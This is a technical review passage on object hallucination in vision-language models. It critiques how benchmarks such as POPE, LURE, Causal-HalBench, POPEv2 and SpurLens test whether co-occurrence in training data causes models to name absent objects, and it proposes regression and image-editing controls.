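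The comparison with base rates matters because the companions, like the absent objects in POPE's co-occurrence split, were chosen by raw counts. A model that named common objects regardless of the picture would still get a high hit ratio for tables.

LLaVA's 46% comes from all the images and its 56% only from those with tables, so the difference of about 10 percentage points doesn't show how much pairing adds. If the ten most common objects overall also made up 56% of LLaVA's errors in table images, the pairing would add nothing, and the published figures would be the same. The pairing could also add more than 10 points. Cars are common in COCO but rare in dining rooms, so the overall list might account for less than 46% of the errors in table images. Applying both lists to the same table images would settle the question.

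POPE uses the same images for its yes/no questions about popular absent objects and about absent objects that often co-occur with the visible ones. MiniGPT-4's published scores imply false-positive rates of about 27% for random absent objects, 46% for popular ones and 50% for co-occurring ones, so most of the increase is between random and popular objects. For InstructBLIP, popularity and co-occurrence contributed about equally to the increase, before any correction for label errors.

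The number of errors may also be small. The pooled shares for MiniGPT-4's table images are multiples of 2% at every list length, as they would be if the model had hallucinated only 50 objects there. If so, the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The hit ratio is biased against the co-occurrence explanation because it counts errors without counting the opportunities for them. If the invented captions were complete lists of what 100,000 photographs show, chairs would be missing from only 4,000 of the 10,000 table photographs, while bicycles might be missing from 9,900. If a model hallucinated each object 400 times, both would contribute equally to the errors, but the hallucination rate would be 10% for chairs and about 4% for bicycles. Dividing each object's errors by the number of images that lack it corrects for this.

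Another doubt is whether counts from COCO reflect what the models were trained on. Hu and colleagues list MiniGPT-4's image training data as Conceptual Captions, SBU and LAION, all collected from the web, plus a small instruction set. The list doesn't include COCO, although parts that MiniGPT-4 inherited from earlier models may have learned from it. LLaVA's instruction data does come from COCO images. Yet the companions counted in COCO accounted for 56% of the errors in table images for each model, as one would expect if COCO's counts mostly reflect how objects appear together in the world.

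### Choosing the absent objects by PMI

HalluScope, a newer benchmark, uses PMI instead of raw counts. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) selected a varied set of COCO images and used detection models and COCO's labels to list the objects in each. They computed PMI from these lists. For each image, they added up each candidate's PMI with all the objects present and took the highest-scoring candidate that their checks found to be absent. They also drew one absent object at random.

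The benchmark has two sets of 3,000 images, one built from COCO's object classes and one from a detector with a wider vocabulary. For the first set, the table shows how often five VLMs wrongly answered questions about objects that were not in the image.

| Model | Random absent object | High-PMI absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% |
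| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Khayatan and colleagues find that accuracy on the high-PMI objects is 8 to 38 points lower than the average for present and random objects across the two sets. They attribute the drop to learned co-occurrence. The gaps are much larger than those left in POPE after relabeling, and they appear in models from several developers.

PMI makes base rates a less likely explanation because, unlike raw counts, it doesn't favour common objects. But the random objects aren't matched to the high-PMI ones for frequency, and the paper's example, a picture of a baseball game, shows how errors can have other causes. The top ten candidates include a baseball glove and a knee pad, but also a wristlet and a power outlet, which look like accidents of small counts. The object finally chosen as absent is a baseball cap, which an object detector had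 reported in that picture before a later check removed it from the list. Something in the image evidently looked enough like a cap for the detector to report one, so a VLM that answers yes may be misidentifying the same thing, or may even be right.

The counts also come from the benchmark's own images and are the same for all five models. They can support the typicality claim but can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 made more than three times as many of these errors as Qwen2-VL.

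The wording of the question had a larger effect than the choice of object. When a question assumed that an absent object was present, for example by asking what color the chair is, LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false assumption only 6% of the time. An analyst who mixes such questions with neutral ones could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of co-occurrence.

Other recent work looks at probabilities during generation, which gives a value for every absent object instead of only those the model names. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, a follow-up by several of POPE's creators, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the scores a VLM gave to object words while it captioned an image with a remote, a bed and a person. Among the absent objects, TV and laptop scored higher than objects that rarely appear with a remote. The published plot covers a single caption, and it doesn't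 separate the effect of the remote from how common TVs and laptops are in general.

*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) measured how much each word in the descriptions of 500 COCO images depended on the picture. Hallucinations were more frequent in and around words that barely depended on the picture, and they often came in pairs of objects that commonly appear together. The object that a hallucinated one commonly appears with may be a word already in the caption, as with the hallucinated cat that led to a hallucinated chair.

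### LURE's co-occurrence score

One widely known analysis scores whole captions. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, present LURE, a method in which a second VLM rewrites captions to remove hallucinated objects. They base it on a statistical analysis of three factors: co-occurrence, the model's uncertainty about a word, and the word's position in the caption. For co-occurrence they define a score for each caption s:

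CoScore(s) = Σₐ Σ_b |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

The first sum runs over the hallucinated objects a in the caption, and the second over all the other objects b that the caption mentions. S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a. Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, reaching 1/2 when the two objects always appear together. In the invented dataset, the term would be 0.27 for table and chair and 0.11 for table and person, so it partly adjusts for base rates.

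Zhou and colleagues found that captions with hallucinations tend to have higher co-occurrence scores than captions without them. They connect this with spurious patterns in the training data.

But the "descriptions" in the formula appear to be the model's own. According to the paper's appendix, MiniGPT-4 generated the image descriptions for this analysis from 5,000 COCO training images, and the appendix mentions no count of pairs in training captions. The instructions published with Zhou and colleagues' code explain how to mask uncertain words, rewrite captions and compute CHAIR, but include no step for the co-occurrence score. If the descriptions are the model's own, the analysis is circular. A model that added chairs to tables for any reason, including poor image recognition, would produce many descriptions with both, and its hallucinated chairs would then get high scores.

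Another problem is that the first sum in the score runs over hallucinated objects only, so a caption without hallucinations scores exactly 0. If the pairs come from the same descriptions, a caption with a hallucinated object and at least one other object always scores above 0, because the caption itself contains the pair. Captions with hallucinations would then score higher whatever the model had learned.

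The published numbers suggest that Zhou and colleagues scored captions some other way. Elsewhere they take the captions whose score is at or above the average and report what fraction of them contain hallucinations. That fraction would be 1 if clean captions scored 0, but the reported values for six VLMs run from 0.106 to 0.295. Clean captions must therefore have received positive scores, perhaps from a sum over all the objects they mention, but the paper doesn't give the rule.

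These fractions are also hard to interpret because the formula counts captions, while the accompanying text describes a ratio of objects. If they are fractions of captions, they are surprisingly low. In the paper's main test, 27% to 71% of captions contained a hallucination, depending on the model, and for every model the fraction among high-scoring captions was below its overall rate. That would mean captions full of familiar pairs were less likely than average to contain an error. If they are fractions of objects, they exceed the overall error rate for four of the six models, equal it for one and fall below it for mPLUG-Owl. Neither comparison is decisive, because the two sets of rates come from different images, but the direction of the association depends on which reading is right.

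Caption length also raises the score, because the formula sums over pairs of objects without dividing by the number of pairs. A caption with three objects, one of them hallucinated, contributes two terms. A caption with six objects, two of them hallucinated, has the same error rate but contributes ten terms. If the terms are equally large on average, the longer caption scores five times as high. The ratio is the same if the sum runs over all objects, not just the hallucinated ones. Long captions are also more likely to contain at least one hallucination, so length alone could make the score and the errors rise together. Averaging over pairs would remove most of this effect.

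LURE's success at reducing hallucinations doesn't support the analysis, because the method doesn't use counted pairs. Zhou and colleagues created training examples for the second VLM by asking GPT-3.5 to list three objects likely to appear in a described scene and to insert one of them into a correct description. They say they avoided counts from any particular dataset because those might be biased. Training without the inserted objects raised the share of MiniGPT-4's captions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 22.6%, but the object-level rate was 4.9% either way.

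### A theorem that points the other way

Zhou and colleagues also argue mathematically that reducing co-occurrence in training data reduces errors. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns two objects, say a table and a chair. For each object, the model receives a list of d features that are normally distributed around a mean. The mean is μ₁ for the table and μ₂ for the chair, and its sign is reversed when the object is absent. The model learns a set of weights for each object by averaging over N training examples. It mentions the chair if the sum of the table's score and the chair's score is positive.

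Let ρ be the fraction of training examples that contain both objects. The theorem states that a model trained with a smaller ρ makes fewer errors on the second object. The proof ends with an expression for the error rate, which simplifies to

error = Φ(−ρM / √(ρ²M + 2ρd/N)), where M = ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖²

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Zhou and colleagues state that this expression increases with ρ, which would complete the proof.

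According to the printed formula, the error falls as ρ grows, so more co-occurrence makes the model more accurate. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by ρ gives Φ(−M / √(M + 2d/(ρN))). As ρ grows, the last term under the root shrinks and the fraction becomes more negative. With M = 2 and d/N = 1, the error is 0.264 when ρ is 0.25 and 0.207 when ρ is 0.5.

The reason is that an earlier step in the proof computes the learned weights from only the examples that contain both objects, but still divides by the total N. Raising ρ therefore has the same effect as giving the model more data. The paper's definition averages over all the examples. The sign reversal makes each example equally informative about the mean, so under that definition the weights should not depend on ρ.

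The error rate also omits the case that matters, an image with a table but no chair, because it covers only images in which both objects are present or both are absent. If the two objects' features are equally strong, the table's positive score and the missing chair's negative score cancel on average, and the model mentions the chair half the time, whatever ρ is. The link from table to chair comes from the decision rule, not from the training data.

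Zhou and colleagues posted the paper in October 2023 and revised it in March 2024. The revised version still contains this proof, and no correction appears in the paper's submission record or the published code's instructions. Because the proof is faulty, the theorem as printed does not support the training-data claim, though the claim could still be true.

### Different models, different hallucinations

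All the tests so far compare objects within a model, but Hu and colleagues compared two models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. They had both models describe the same 2,000 COCO images in detail, then used a language model to extract the objects mentioned and a vision model to check which of them were in the images.

MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars. Given a picture of an airplane on a runway, MiniGPT-4 added a cloud, and mPLUG-Owl added a person and a truck. The table shows how many of their most frequently hallucinated objects the two models shared, for all the images and for kitchens alone.

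| Length of each list | Shared, all images | Shared, kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 9 | 9 |

Rank-biased overlap, which also takes order into account, runs from 0 for completely different lists to 1 for identical ones. For the top 20, it was 0.21 over all images and 0.35 for kitchens. One model's kitchen errors tended to be fixtures and appliances, while the other's also included things used for dining.

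This is evidence against the simplest version of the common-cause explanation, in which the structure of the world is enough to determine the errors. Both models were tested on the same images, and real kitchens are the same for both, so under that explanation the lists should be more alike. The errors must depend partly on the models themselves.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which differs considerably. They list COCO and LLaVA's instruction data among the sources for mPLUG-Owl but not for MiniGPT-4. But the models also have different vision encoders and language models, and Hu and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues about which model has the larger encoder. The checking method could also have contributed. Sky has no clear outline, so a vision model built to find objects may fail to report it, and a correct mention would then count as a hallucination.

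Most importantly, nobody counted any pairs in the two training sets. MiniGPT-4 might mention clouds because its training captions often do, with or without airplanes. A stronger test would compare the PMI of each pair, such as airplane and cloud, in the two models' training data. If co-occurrence in the data matters, the model whose data has the higher PMI for that pair should hallucinate clouds more often in photographs of airplanes. This comparison would largely cancel out the effects of anything the two models share, including the test photographs and any errors in their labels.

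### A regression with the obvious controls

The weaknesses of these studies suggest what a careful correlational analysis would look like. It would have one row for each combination of an image and an object absent from it, and would estimate the probability p that the model names that object:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ log₂ c(a, o) + β₂ log₂ c(a) + β₃ log₂ c(o) + β₄ log L + β₅ log A + β₆ log T

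Here o is the absent object and a is the visible object most closely associated with it. In the model's training data, c(a, o) is the number of captions that mention both objects, and c(a) and c(o) are the numbers that mention each. L measures caption length, A is the area that a takes up in the image, and T is the typical area of o in images where it appears. Pairs that never occur together need a small constant added to their count, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

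The coefficient of interest, β₁, gives the effect of pair frequency when both base rates stay the same. Using PMI instead of raw counts would change β₂ and β₃ but not β₁, because log₂ c(a, o) equals PMI plus log₂ c(a) plus log₂ c(o) minus a constant.

In the invented dataset, tables and chairs appear together five times as often as they would by chance, which is 2.32 doublings. If β₁ were 0.3, this co-occurrence would multiply the odds of a hallucinated chair by e^(0.3 × 2.32), or about 2. A model that would otherwise hallucinate a chair in 10% of table photographs would do so in about 18%.

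A sum over all visible objects would grow with the number of objects in the picture, a problem like the one in LURE's score. Using only the closest companion avoids this, and averaging is another option. Researchers should choose before they see the results. For captions, they should also try companions that the model has already mentioned.

Caption length is partly a result of hallucination, since naming absent objects makes a caption longer. Counting only the correctly named objects gives a better measure of L. Yes/no questions don't need this control.

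Size enters as two variables, A and T, because an absent object has no size in the image. A is included because a large table may be a stronger cue than a small one in the background. T accounts for forks being easier than refrigerators to overlook or to hallucinate in a blurry corner.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, examined some of these influences in a related task, in which a VLM has to name five marked objects at once. They report that errors depend on how much an object stands out and how frequent it is, among other things. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a whisk beside a knife when asked about it directly, but answered "fork" when it had to name several objects together. Co-occurrence could explain this error, because forks often appear with knives, but so could resemblance, because a whisk looks somewhat like a fork. A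 regression should therefore include a measure of resemblance, such as the highest score that a separate object detector gives the absent object anywhere in the image.

Giving each absent object its own intercept would be an even stricter control. β₁ would then depend entirely on comparisons within each object, such as how often the model hallucinates chairs in images with tables and in images without them. The intercept would absorb the chair's base rate and anything else specific to chairs, such as any tendency of the matching program to count other seats as chairs.

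The number of rows overstates the amount of evidence. Using 80 object classes and 500 images would produce more than 35,000 rows but only 3,160 distinct pairs of objects, many of which never appear together. Rows that involve the same objects are not independent, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole objects instead of single rows.

A β₁ close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would count against the training-data claim, but a clearly positive β₁ could also arise because the objects often appear together in the world or in the language model's training text. Running the same regression with counts from a large text corpus, and again with counts from image captions the model was not trained on, can help separate these explanations. If counts from the training captions predict the model's errors no better than counts from the other captions, the correlation gives no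 reason to attribute the errors to its training data in particular.

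## Editing the image to see whether the surrounding scene causes the error

Photographs with tables also differ from those without them in other ways, such as the kind of room, the number of objects and the chance of a half-hidden chair. Counting co-occurrences cannot separate the table's influence from these differences, but editing the image can. A researcher takes a photograph with a table and no chair, asks the VLM whether there is a chair, then replaces the table with something unrelated and asks again. If nothing else in the image has changed, the edit must have caused any change in the answer.

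Suppose a model reports chairs in 30 of 100 such photographs, and in 12 of the 100 after the tables are removed. The tables then account for 18 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 12 have some other cause. But the net figure doesn't show whether 18 answers changed from yes to no, or 25 changed from yes to no and seven from no to yes. The seven would suggest that editing also disturbs the answers in ways unrelated to tables.

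Many studies instead start with an image of a table with chairs, delete the chairs and ask the model about chairs. This shows whether the model reports an object that is no longer in the image, but it doesn't test the table's influence, because the table is present both before and after the edit. Testing that would also require a copy with both the chairs and the table removed. Both edited copies would contain any traces left by the deleted chairs, so a difference in the model's answers would come mainly from the table.

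### Replacing the usual companion

Xu and colleagues made the first kind of edit for their benchmark, Causal-HalBench. They started with COCO validation photographs and considered each labelled object for replacement. For each one, they picked another object in the picture as the context object, favouring objects that often appear with the first. They then listed the objects that appear least often with the context object and used Gemini, Google's VLM, to choose the one that would fit best into the picture. The paper's illustration shows skis under a bear's paw, where one would expect a person.

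Gemini next described the photograph and rewrote the description with the new object in place of the old one. A segmentation model outlined the old object, and the researchers enlarged the outline so that its shape would reveal less about that object. An image generator then filled in the outlined area to match the new description (inpainting). After discarding poor results by hand, the researchers had 1,387 edited images from 757 originals.

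The main questions concern absent objects that often appear with the replaced one. There are two for each edit, so each model answers 2,774 questions about the original photographs and the same number about the edited ones. Other questions ask about the context object, which is in both versions, and about the new object, which is only in the edited one. The benchmark has three metrics:

- **Absent-object accuracy change:** accuracy on absent objects after the edit, minus accuracy before it.
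- **Context-object accuracy change:** accuracy on the context object before the edit, minus accuracy after it.
- **Counterfactual-object hallucination rate:** the share of new objects that the model fails to report.

Only the absent-object metric measures object hallucination in the sense used here. The table gives this metric as false-positive rates and also shows the change for the context object.

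| Model | False positives, original | False positives, edited | Fall (points) | Fall in correct "yes" for context object (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
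| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.2 | 3.6 |

### Why most of the effects are small

Replacing the companion made a clear difference for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5. For the other seven models, accuracy on absent objects rose by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, where 0.2 points is about six questions out of 2,774. The paper gives no margins of error, but if the questions were independent, the margins would be roughly one to two points, larger than most of these gains.

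Some models had little room to improve. Qwen2.5-VL made so few errors on the original photographs that a half-point fall in its error rate removed about a fifth of them. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-NeXT made many more errors on the originals and still made nearly all of them on the edited versions.

These results count against the idea that most of these errors depend on one particular co-occurring object. They don't refute the broader claim that the scene causes them, because replacing one object leaves the rest of the scene in place. A dining room without its table may still have a sideboard, a hanging lamp and a stack of plates, any of which could lead a model to report a chair. The errors that remain after the edit could also come from a tendency to report common objects, from something that resembles the absent object, or from a real object that COCO's annotators missed, which would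 count as an error in both versions of the image.

Even the large effects need a control. After the edit, every model answered yes less often when asked about absent objects, but also when asked about the context object, which was still in the image. In seven of the nine models, the fall was larger for the context object. Models may use an object's usual companions to recognise it, which would support the claim that the scene causes the error. Or inpainting may have damaged the context object, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge can happen, or made the models more likely to answer no to every question. A control edit could separate these explanations by replacing the original object with one equally typical of the scene. If false positives fell just as much, the editing itself would be responsible.

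The third metric is misleading in another way. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL, which failed to report 27.3% of the new objects. But it also failed to report 30.0% of the context objects in the unedited photographs, so its miss rate is high whether or not an object is out of place. Six of the nine models missed the out-of-place objects less often than the context objects.

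Captions changed in the opposite direction from the yes/no answers. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 29.0% of its captions for the whole benchmark and in 38.8% of those for edited images, which implies a rate of about 11% for the originals. The paper treats this increase as further evidence of spurious correlations, but removing an object's usual companion should make a model less likely to add that object. The model might have named the replaced objects, such as the missing skier, or things that the image generator added but no label recorded. A list of the objects counted as hallucinations would help show which happened.

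### Blacking out an object

Li and colleagues built POPEv2, a successor to POPE, from 500 photographs in COCO's training set. In each photograph, they covered one object's COCO bounding box with a black rectangle, and people checked that the object was no longer visible. The covered objects took up 5% to 25% of the picture. When a photograph had several objects in that range, they chose the one whose class was rarest in their collection so far, to keep the classes balanced. Each model answered "Is there a <object> in the image?" for the original and the covered version.

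| Model | Correctly says no when the object is covered | Correctly says yes when it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0% | 94.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2% | 92.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2% | 94.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B reported about half of the covered objects as present. The three Qwen2-VL models are the most informative comparison, because developers usually train the different sizes of a model family on much the same data. If that is true here, models trained on the same pairings had false-positive rates from under 6% to almost 36%, so the pairings alone cannot determine the rate. The smallest model had the lowest rate partly because it answered "no" more often in general, since it also missed more of the visible objects. But it did only 6 to 8 points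 worse than the other two on visible objects, and 16 and 30 points better on covered ones.

These figures don't show how much the scene contributed. Li and colleagues chose the objects by size and rarity, not by how strongly they are associated with the rest of the picture, and did not remove the accompanying objects from any copy of the image. A covered toaster in a kitchen and a covered toaster on a lawn would count the same. As a first step, the published benchmark could be used to compare such cases if someone scored how well each object fits its scene.

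### Images the model had trained on

POPEv2 uses training images to test how well VLMs use what they learned in training. To see whether familiarity with the images matters, Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with COCO validation images, which they treated as unseen, and tested LLaVA-1.5 on both sets. The model had a higher F1 on the validation images. They conclude that models may overfit to patterns in their training data and rely on those patterns even when the picture has changed.

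This is the only comparison among these image-editing studies that varies whether a picture was in the training data, but it doesn't isolate co-occurrence. If LLaVA-1.5 had learned that keyboards go with monitors, it would apply that association to new photographs as well as familiar ones. A worse score on familiar photographs fits better with memory of individual pictures, in which the model has learned that a particular desk has a keyboard and still reports one after it is edited out. The difference in F1 could also come partly from answers about objects that were visible. Reporting false positives separately, for several models, would make the result easier to interpret.

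A second experiment compared LLaVA-1.5's training captions with the captions it wrote for the same pictures after training. Measured by CHAIR, the training captions contained almost no hallucinations, while the model's captions contained many. This makes it unlikely that the model copied false statements from the training captions. Co-occurrence could still be the cause, because accurate captions of dining rooms would still mention tables and chairs together.

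The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. If GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction answers from the same COCO object lists that CHAIR uses, the training captions would score nearly perfectly on CHAIR regardless of what the pictures showed. Li and colleagues then probed the model's layers and trained it to unlearn its hallucinated phrases, but these experiments address where the error arises rather than the role of the scene.

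### Deleting half of a common pair

*ReactBench* selects pairs of objects that often appear together. Its Relational Erasure task uses Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people labelled objects and the relations between them, such as mustard on a hot dog. A pair qualifies if it appears in at least 50 images and if one object is present in at least 20% of the images that contain the other. An editing model then deletes one of the two objects, for example the mustard, and the VLM answers 12 questions about the edited image. The task has 1,595 images and 19,140 questions.

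The selection rule uses conditional frequency, so a very common object such as a person can qualify as a partner for almost any reasonably frequent object. The task also has no comparison set in which the deleted object is unusual.

With ordinary prompting, accuracy ranged from 29.3% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B to 64.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. On the same images, Qwen3-VL-32B was wrong 9.8% of the time when a yes/no question first mentioned that the object is normally there, and 67.0% of the time when an open question asked which of two absent things was present, such as a line of mustard or a bicycle. The scene therefore cannot explain the gap.

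The reminder about what is normal was meant to encourage hallucinations, but models answered most accurately when given it. It may have been a clue that something was missing. The scoring also counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so a model that calls a bare bun a napkin would be counted as hallucinating even though it didn't name the missing mustard.

*ReactBench* also asked models to reason step by step and had a language model sort the resulting errors into three sub-causes:

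- **Part-whole completion (26.9%):** the model adds a missing part of something visible, such as the handle of a wok.
- **Activity-entity completion (33.2%):** the model adds something that an activity normally involves. Given a boy with an empty baseball glove, one model described a ball inside it, slightly compressed from impact.
- **Scene-object association (34.8%):** the model adds something typical of the place, such as a laptop on an office desk.

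The remaining 5.1% did not fit any category. These shares are hard to interpret as evidence of causes, since the sorting instructions presuppose co-occurrence. They also vary widely between models given the same pictures. Part-whole completion accounts for 44% of the errors of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking but 6% of those of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The categories may still help an experimenter choose pairs, because wheels are part of a skateboard, whereas a table and a chair can appear separately.

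In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built another benchmark from images that already caused models to hallucinate. They masked objects in COCO photographs and, for each model, selected the images where at least five of its ten descriptions still named the missing object. The benchmark consists of the roughly 800 images that met this threshold for every model used in the selection, including LLaVA-1.5. On these images, LLaVA-1.5-7B reported the missing object in 52.2% of its answers to direct questions and 68.6% of its descriptions. The selection inflates both rates, so they are poor estimates of how often the model hallucinates on ordinary photographs.

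The masked objects that models hallucinated were typical of their scenes: sinks in bathrooms, boats at the waterfront and trains on railways. This fits the typicality claim, but the number of successful cases for each object has to be compared with the number of times that object was masked. If most of the objects masked in bathrooms were sinks, sinks would top the list even if models were no more likely to hallucinate a masked sink than a masked toothbrush.

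### Adding a rabbit and removing a tree

In *Who Brings the Frisbee* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues edited the scenes in images and had models describe them freely. Given a photograph of a boy running across a green field, the VLM InstructBLIP described a frisbee that was not there. The researchers suspected that the boy or the grass had caused the error. They first counted which correctly named objects appeared alongside hallucinated ones. For InstructBLIP, the most frequent were trees, water, sky, beaches and roads.

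They edited the images in two ways. One edit removed the visible object that most often accompanied hallucinations and filled the gap by inpainting. The other pasted a small picture of a rabbit into the top left corner without changing the rest of the scene. The table shows the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, for 500 COCO images and for AMBER, a benchmark with its own human annotations.

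| Edit | InstructBLIP, AMBER | mPLUG-Owl2, AMBER | InstructBLIP, COCO | mPLUG-Owl2, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 40.4% | 58.6% | 60.2% |
| Rabbit added | 27.2% | 29.0% | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| Accompanying object removed | 46.2% | 46.0% | 48.8% | 59.9% |

If the surrounding scene causes hallucinations, removing the accompanying object should reduce them. On COCO, removal reduced hallucinations for InstructBLIP but made almost no difference for mPLUG-Owl2. On AMBER, it increased them for both models, although the paper's text reports that removal lowered the AMBER scores, which contradicts its table. Huang and colleagues suggest that removing large objects left remnants of the background that caused new errors. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from this experiment whether the prediction was wrong or the editing was flawed.

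Adding the rabbit reduced hallucinations in all four cases, although the grass, trees and people were still there. In the frisbee photograph, InstructBLIP described the rabbit and no longer mentioned a frisbee. The rabbit may have weakened the scene's influence, or it may have given the model something else to write about. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were present. On AMBER, coverage fell from 52.4% to 47.8% for InstructBLIP and from 53% to 44.7% for mPLUG-Owl2.

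A follow-up with mPLUG-Owl2 has a better control because it compares adding related and unrelated objects. When the researchers pasted in objects from a category related to the original picture, 55.4% of descriptions contained a hallucination. With unrelated objects, such as a bird in a kitchen, the rate was 44.8%. When they blended the objects into the background by inpainting, the rates were 63.2% and 51.8%. The rate was about 11 points higher for related objects with both methods. Any general effect of adding an object should be the same for related and unrelated objects, so this difference is the paper's best evidence that the content of the scene matters.

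In that follow-up, the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned also rose from 76.1% to 96.6% when the researchers pasted in unrelated objects. There is no obvious reason why adding a small picture of a bird to a kitchen would make a model mention nearly everything else in the room. The images or the scoring may have differed from those of the baseline, so the comparison may not be reliable.

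### Traces of the edit

A black rectangle removes an object's pixels but keeps its position, size and proportions. A long, thin rectangle below a skier's boots is a good clue to what it covers. An object's shadow, its reflection and the posture of a person holding it can also remain in the image. In one *ReactBench* question about what is beneath a skateboard whose wheels the editor removed, "a slight shadow" is an accepted answer.

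Inpainting hides the outline but may introduce other errors. Annotators rejected about 60% of the edited images they checked for *ReactBench*. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked the images in a benchmark made with FLUX, the image-generator family also used for Causal-HalBench. Before filtering, 37.3% of the generated images had visible defects, and people could tell generated images from originals 74.8% of the time. After strict filtering, the figures were 2.4% and 57.6%. If guessing would give 50%, people still did slightly better than chance on the filtered images. A VLM may also respond to flaws that people don't notice.

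Xu and colleagues checked their edits by cropping the edited area and using CLIP to score how well it matched "a photo of" the old object and of the new one. The old object's score fell from 26.5 to 22.4, while the new object's rose from 20.6 to 27.5, so the edits mostly worked. The old object still scored slightly higher after the edit than the new object had before it. Some trace of the old object may have remained, or the two objects may simply look alike.

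Yang and colleagues found that masking an object once often left parts of it visible, so they repeated the masking until a detector no longer found it. A model trained on the repeatedly masked images to reduce hallucination hallucinated in 4.0% of captions, compared with 9.2% after training on images masked once. Incomplete removal can therefore change results by more than the scene did for most models in Causal-HalBench, though the two studies' percentages measure different things.

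*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) removed the object without painting over it, by dropping the pieces of the image that contained it before the vision encoder processed them. It then compared photographs that contained a typical companion of the object, or cue, with photographs that did not. Because it deleted the object from both groups in the same way, this comes close to the two-copy comparison, except that the groups consist of different photographs. The table shows how often three VLMs reported the deleted object in COCO images, and how often they reported an object that had never been there.

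| Model | Deleted, with cue | Deleted, without cue | Never there, with cue | Never there, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 35.3% | 15.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 34.8% | 15.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 40.0% | 16.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

The cue is associated with an increase of about 20 points or more when the object has been deleted and 12 to 19 points when it was never there. This is stronger evidence for the scene claim than most of the before-and-after results, but it isn't conclusive, because photographs with a bird feeder also tend to show more gardens and branches. GPT-4 proposed the cues, and Hosseini and colleagues report the one with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the average effect. They also checked the gaps against a random baseline and left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's annotators often fail to label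 them.

Without the cue, Qwen2-VL reported 15.1% of deleted objects but only 1.8% of objects that were never there. Part of that difference may come from the rest of the scene, since a photograph that once contained a bird probably looks like a place for birds. Part may also come from the deletion itself, which produces an input unlike anything in training. Qwen2-VL answered yes even for 5.5% of completely black images. The error rate on deleted objects therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the error rate on objects that were never there.

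### When guessing from context is reasonable

Suppose 80% of photographs of a desk with a monitor also show a keyboard, so the odds of a keyboard are 4 to 1. In one such photograph, a black rectangle covers the area in front of the monitor. If a rectangle of that shape is three times as likely when there is a keyboard underneath as when there isn't, the odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. A person asked whether there was a keyboard might sensibly say yes.

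Whether that answer is a hallucination depends on how the question is worded. "Is there a keyboard in the image?" can mean either "Did the photographed desk have a keyboard?" or "Is a keyboard visible?" POPEv2 uses this wording and counts yes as wrong. Yang and colleagues instead ask whether there is "any visible" object, which rules out guesses about what is behind the mask. Comparing the two wordings on the same covered images would show how many of the errors are reasonable guesses.

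Inpainting gives a model less reason to guess, because the image now shows a bare desk where the keyboard was. But a chair could still be behind the table or just outside a blurred area, so a model that says yes may be giving a probable answer to a question that allows only yes or no. Asking for a probability, or allowing "can't tell", would distinguish a model that mistakenly detects a chair from one that infers a chair is there.

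### The model stays the same

Well-controlled image edits can show that the surrounding scene causes a model's error, because they change the picture, keep the model fixed and measure the change in its answers. Showing that the error comes from co-occurrence in the training data requires keeping the photographs the same and changing the training data. None of these studies trained a model on data with different object pairings to test what caused its errors. A model that learned the link between tables and chairs from captions could respond to every edit exactly like one that learned it from text alone.

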